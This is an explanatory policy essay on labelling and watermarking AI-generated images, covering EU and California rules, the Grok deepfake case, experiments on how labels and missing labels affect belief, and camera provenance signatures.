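The first draft of the EU code suggested that makers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) only "encouraged" model makers to add watermarks at the model level, and it defines that word as purely voluntary. Signatories who publish under free and open-source licences don't have to ban users from stripping metadata marks, only advise against it in the documentation.

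The code also relaxes the rule on keeping signing keys secret when a model runs on the user's own machine. The rule is hard to meet there because anyone can download the software, and anyone who extracts the key can sign whatever they like.

The AI Act has a larger gap. Its marking duty applies to AI systems, such as an app or website, and not to the models inside them, as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out. Open-source systems are not exempt, but a company that only publishes weights probably has no marking duty, which falls instead on whoever turns the weights into an app. The researchers would put more of the burden on the few companies able to build advanced image models, for example by classifying those models as a systemic risk, which brings extra obligations.

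Softer wording was defensible for text, because a strict rule would have required a mark that ordinary fine-tuning largely erases. It is harder to defend for images, because many small services use a model with few changes. Those services now have to make an effort to add a mark. If the mark came with the model, their images would carry it unless they made an effort to remove it.

### Where harmful fakes come from

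The evidence on this is thin. The best-documented recent case concerns sexual images made with Grok, a famous chatbot. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok generated around the end of 2025, when people could request them on the social network X. About half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. By mid-January the share had fallen below 10%, which suggests that X had added safeguards, but people could still generate fully nude images on Grok's own website and app. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people it suspected were minors. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that WIRED had found explicit fakes of celebrities among Grok's public creations.

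Grok's maker, xAI, is not on the list of signatories to the EU's labelling code, but Grok's pictures carried metadata marking them as AI-made when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested it. A label would have done little for the victims of Grok's fake pictures, who suffer even when every viewer knows the picture is fake. The safeguards that helped on X restricted which pictures Grok could generate. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, the EU's Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's separate website and app, so people could still make such pictures there despite the pressure on X.

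It is much harder to say which tools people use for fraud and election deception. An investigator can usually name the generator only if it left a mark or if, as with Grok, the pictures appeared publicly under its name. Fakes from unmarked tools tend to stay unattributed, so a count of traced cases would overstate participating companies' share of the harm.

### Pressure on the places that supply the tools

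Even if a regulator can't find every user of an open-weight model, it can find the site that distributes it. From 1 January 2027, California will forbid hosting sites to knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the hidden mark the state requires (Mayer Brown (2025) describes the rule as first enacted). A California Legislature analysis of the bill defines a hosting site as one that lets Californians download a generator's source code or weights, whether or not they pay. The rule therefore covers published weights, which the EU's marking duty probably doesn't.

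The word "knowingly" could weaken the rule considerably. Hugging Face hosts a huge number of altered models, and nobody can tell from a model's name whether its mark survived merging with another model. The site could test popular models by generating a few pictures and running a detector, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did, but it may be better off legally if it doesn't. It is also unclear whether a model complies if the download includes a marking step that the user can delete. If it does, hosts can comply easily without stopping users who are determined to make unmarked pictures.

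If it doesn't, the rule could harm open research. Hosts might remove old models, experimental ones and variants whose makers can't afford to mark them. The studies of durable marks themselves required researchers to download a model, alter it and compare the result with the original. Marking can also make the output worse. In one of Xue and colleagues' tests, making a text mark strong enough to be reliable raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model, from 4.1 to 5.0.

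App stores are a more promising way to put pressure on small services. Of the 16 mobile apps in the 2025 survey, 11 added no hidden mark to any picture. App stores in Europe or America could check an AI app's marking before listing it, as those in China do. A few test pictures would be enough for the check, and the threat of removal would affect developers in any country who want to sell to iPhone users.

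Payment firms and cloud providers could in principle apply similar pressure by refusing to handle subscriptions for services that don't mark their output, or to rent them computers. This would work best against businesses that charge for removing labels, as some of the services in the survey did. But it would put decisions about AI policy in the hands of companies with little knowledge of it, and honest small developers would find it hard to appeal. It would have no effect on someone running a free model on their own computer.

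Social platforms can require users to declare AI content and penalise those who don't. They can't reject everything without a certificate, as the Kimberley Process does with rough diamonds, because nearly all genuine pictures lack one too.

All these measures weaken outside the jurisdictions that adopt them. If Hugging Face removes a model, a site outside California's reach can still host a copy, and copying the file takes almost no effort. Even within the EU, a service can claim to mark its output without doing it well. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Article 50 doesn't require an independent audit of the mark.

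### If a few large companies make most AI media

Supporters of voluntary agreements can reply that outsiders matter little if they produce only a small share of synthetic media, and they may well be right. Eight of the ten companies with their own models, including Google and OpenAI, were already marking pictures in 2025, before any European or American law required it. Almost all the services that disclosed an outside model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, so marks built in by a handful of companies could reach many small apps that would never join an agreement.

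Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, make a more careful version of this argument. They compare watermarks to wastewater testing, which shows how widely a disease has spread without diagnosing anyone. A music streaming service could use watermarks to estimate how much of its catalogue came from AI, and a university could do the same for student work. Weak watermarks are good enough for this, because errors on individual files matter less in a large total. People would also have less reason to strip watermarks if platforms used them only for counting.

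Susser and colleagues acknowledge that self-hosted models and companies that opt out would remain blind spots. A count of marked files would therefore usually give only a minimum for the number of AI-made files. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many unmarked files AI made.

The argument is much weaker for deliberate deception, because deceivers can choose their tools. Suppose large companies make 950 of every 1,000 AI pictures and mark them all. Ten of the 1,000 are fraudulent, and eight of those come from tools outside the agreement. The agreement then covers 95% of AI pictures but only 20% of the fraudulent ones. Marking would still catch some careless fraudsters, who use whatever app is most convenient. The number caught depends on how hard it is to find a tool of similar quality that doesn't mark its output, and at present anyone can download one for free.

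## What an unlabelled file tells a viewer

Most pictures online carry no label. Some are real photographs, some come from generators that add no mark, and some had a mark that a screenshot or a platform removed. A viewer can't tell which, but may still take the missing label as a sign that the picture is real. That inference is more justified when a larger share of AI images carry a label.

### The arithmetic of partial coverage

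In an invented example, AI made 40 of the 100 images in a feed. Companies in a labelling agreement produced 28 of those 40 (70%), and half of their marks survive and appear to viewers as labels, so 14 images carry a label. Of the 86 without one, 26 are AI-made. A viewer who knew all this would put the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made at about 30%, compared with 40% if there were no labels.

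In general, let *b* be the share of images that AI made, *c* the share of those that come from participating companies, and *s* the share of their marks that reach the viewer. If nobody wrongly labels a real photograph, then

P(AI | no label) = *b*(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *bcs*)

The top line counts the AI images without a label and the bottom line counts all images without a label.

| AI images from participating companies (*c*) | Marks that reach viewers (*s*) | Images with a label | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made |
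|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 14 | 30% |
| 95% | 50% | 19 | 26% |
| 70% | 90% | about 25 | 20% |
| 95% | 90% | about 34 | 9% |

Signing up more companies helps little if platforms fail to show their marks, as often happened in Indicator's March 2026 audit.

These figures are averages over all AI images, most of which aren't meant to deceive. Suppose a viewer sees a shocking picture of a politician, of a kind that is fake half the time, in a feed that has reached the bottom row of the table. If such fakes were labelled at the average rate, a missing label would cut the chance that the picture is fake from 50% to about 13%. But if the people who make them use a participating company's tool only a fifth of the time, and strip the marks from half of those images, the chance is still 47%.

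Better labelling of ordinary images makes this mistake worse. At the rates in the top row, the same viewer would have estimated 39%, which is much closer to the truth.

### The implied truth effect

Researchers documented this kind of inference before platforms began labelling AI images. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began marking some false news stories as disputed by fact-checkers. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how these warnings affected stories without them. They modelled mathematically a reader who knows that fact-checkers have examined some headlines but doesn't know which ones. In this model, a missing warning makes a headline seem slightly more likely to be true, whatever the reader believed beforehand.

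They then showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw warnings on six of the false headlines. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the first group rated false headlines at 0.220 and true ones at 0.530. The second group rated false headlines with a warning at 0.187, but it rated false headlines without one at 0.229 and true headlines at 0.542. These increases were about a third the size of the drop the warnings caused. Of the participants asked, 21.5% thought somebody had checked and verified the headlines without warnings.

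A second experiment, with 1,568 people, compared three groups. The first saw no stamps and would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. The second saw a large red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. The third also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. In that group, the boost to unstamped headlines disappeared and reversed slightly, because a missing stamp now meant that nobody had checked the headline.

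David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference is "perfectly rational". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that explaining the labelling policy to people doesn't remove the effect, perhaps because the inference is rational.

### Experiments with AI labels

AI labels make people more sceptical of misleading AI images. In two surveys from late 2023, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI images that fact-checkers had found misleading (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Labels of various kinds lowered belief in the posts' claims by a modest 0.21 standard deviations in one survey and 0.25 in the other. In the first survey, a plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief less (0.14) than one calling the media manipulated (0.27). Because every post was misleading, the surveys couldn't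 measure how labels affect belief in true claims or real photographs.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person judged 24 posts that combined a real or AI-made image with a true or false claim. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels on all the AI images, and for the last group one-third of the labelling was wrong.

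| Image and claim | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | more people rejected the claim |
| AI image, true claim | fewer people believed the claim |
| Real photograph, false claim | fewer people rejected the claim |
| Real photograph, true claim | no clear difference |

People seem to have treated the label as a judgment of the claim, although it describes only how the image was made. The benefit was also small. People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't. Overall, the groups that saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

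Putting a false caption on a real photograph is an old way to mislead people. AI labels don't flag such captions, and in this experiment the labels made them slightly more effective.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested the effect of a missing label more directly. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI images, and labelled only three of the six. Participants rated how likely it was that the event in each picture had really happened. Labels lowered the rating by about 9 points out of 100, and seeing labels on other posts raised the rating of unlabelled pictures by about 2. Some of this extra trust was justified, because real photographs gained slightly more than unlabelled AI images, whose gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

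If the 2-point gain is accurate for AI images and stays the same however many images carry labels, labels would reduce average belief in AI images as long as platforms labelled more than about one in six. Most of the platforms in Indicator's audit label more than that share of output from large companies, but the share could well be lower for deliberate fakes.

Other studies differ on how labelling affects unlabelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic and that labels lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled images. Its explanation is that seeing labels made people think unlabelled AI images were more authentic but also made them more suspicious in general,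 and the two effects cancelled out. It found no effect of labels on whether people thought an image was true.

A missing label therefore probably does reassure viewers, but only a little, at least after a few minutes with mock posts. None of these experiments followed people over months on a real feed, where they might learn to rely on labels more or to ignore them.

Studies of AI labels on text have mixed results too. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 participants in which an AI label on science posts made misinformation more credible and reduced trust in correct information. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans about policy messages. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports that most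 participants believed the labels, but the messages persuaded them just as much.

### Whether people notice the label

In most of these experiments the label was hard to miss. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested labels in a more ordinary setting. The researchers gave 2,870 British adults a real news article about protests in California, illustrated with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI version. Some readers saw a line of text under the picture giving its source. The researchers then asked whether the image was AI-generated.

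| Picture | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with agency credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, with AI label | 51.6% |

The label raised correct answers by only about 6 points, although readers spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page. Participants had to answer yes or no, so many of those who hadn't noticed the label were probably guessing. The test also used a single article and a small caption. More people would probably have noticed a bolder label, but platforms have reasons to keep labels discreet, since they can put viewers off a post.

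### Wrong labels and convenient denials

Readers in that experiment who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the publisher's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. They also rated the publisher lower. Adena and colleagues didn't assign these beliefs at random, so some readers may have suspected AI because they already distrusted the publisher. But the result suggests that wrongly labelling a real photograph as AI-made could hurt the photographer or newspaper.

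Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images, Höltervennhoff and colleagues report. The new wording is less accusatory but also less informative.

Even a low error rate can make labels unreliable where AI images are rare. Suppose a platform wrongly labels 2% of real photographs and correctly labels 35% of AI images, the combined rate in the first example. If 40 of every 100 pictures are AI-made, about 8% of the labels are wrong. If only five are, the platform labels about 1.9 real photographs for every 1.75 AI images, so more than half the labels are wrong. AI images are probably similarly rare among news photographs from established agencies.

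Some wrong labels are deliberate. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, which summarises the report by Young and colleagues, warns of attacks that make real content appear synthetic. A visible AI logo is the easiest label to fake, because anyone with an image editor can paste one onto a real photograph.

A person caught on genuine video can claim, without forging a label, that the video is AI-made and that somebody removed the mark. Researchers call the advantage liars gain from such doubts the liar's dividend. In the first example, 30% of unlabelled images are AI-made, so the excuse is plausible. Better AI labels would weaken the excuse for ordinary pictures, but the accused can always reply that a forger would have used a tool that doesn't mark its output.

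### Labelling real photographs instead

A signed record from the camera would be better evidence against that denial than a missing AI label. Using a generator that doesn't mark its output would no longer help a forger, who would have to get a camera to sign a fake, for instance by photographing a screen. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose Content Credentials support it.

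As long as few photographs carry such a record, its absence means almost nothing. If six of the 60 real photographs in the first example were signed, 40 of the 94 unsigned images, or 43%, would be AI-made. With no signatures the share was 40%, so viewers would be right to treat the origin of an unsigned picture as unknown.

Viewers might not read a camera label this way. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label, which their experiment didn't include. The "TRUE" stamps in the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues were verdicts on a claim, but *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that a camera label doesn't verify the event in the picture. A photograph of a flood ten years ago, reposted as today's news, would still qualify for a camera label, which might make the false caption more convincing.

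### Old photographs, cheap phones and anonymous witnesses

The other objections concern people who can't supply a signature. Twentieth-century photographs have no camera signature. An archive could sign its scans, but viewers would then have to trust the archive. Defenders of camera labels can reply that old pictures often have other evidence to support them, such as a negative or a newspaper that printed them before AI generators existed. That reply works for famous photographs but not for a family snapshot that surfaces in a court case.

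Cheap phones are a harder problem. Microsoft concludes that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, because the device needs secure hardware to protect the record. Apple's version works on only two expensive phones. Secure hardware may well spread to cheaper phones as people replace their old ones, but for years signed pictures would come mainly from news agencies and richer countries. If editors began to prefer signed footage, they would be less likely to use a video of a police beating filmed on an old phone.

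A provenance record could also identify a witness who needs to stay anonymous. Apple's shared signature hides whose iPhone took a picture, and a newsroom can replace the camera's record with its own. But someone who posts directly to a social network from another make of phone has neither protection.

Supporters can answer all these objections by saying that "unsigned" means "unknown", never "fake". That is accurate while signatures are rare. But if 54 of the 60 real photographs in the example were signed, 46 images would lack a signature, and 40 of them, or 87%, would be AI-made. A viewer who assumed that an unsigned picture was fake would then usually be right. The six real photographs misjudged this way would include old photographs and pictures from cheap phones and anonymous witnesses.

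Susser and colleagues argue that deterring people from removing records requires checkers to treat a missing record as suspicious, which is fair only if all content carries one. Browsers could warn about sites without certificates because free certificates were available to nearly every honest site. Photographers have nothing comparable yet. Until they do, platforms could show camera labels where they exist and avoid hiding or flagging pictures that lack one.
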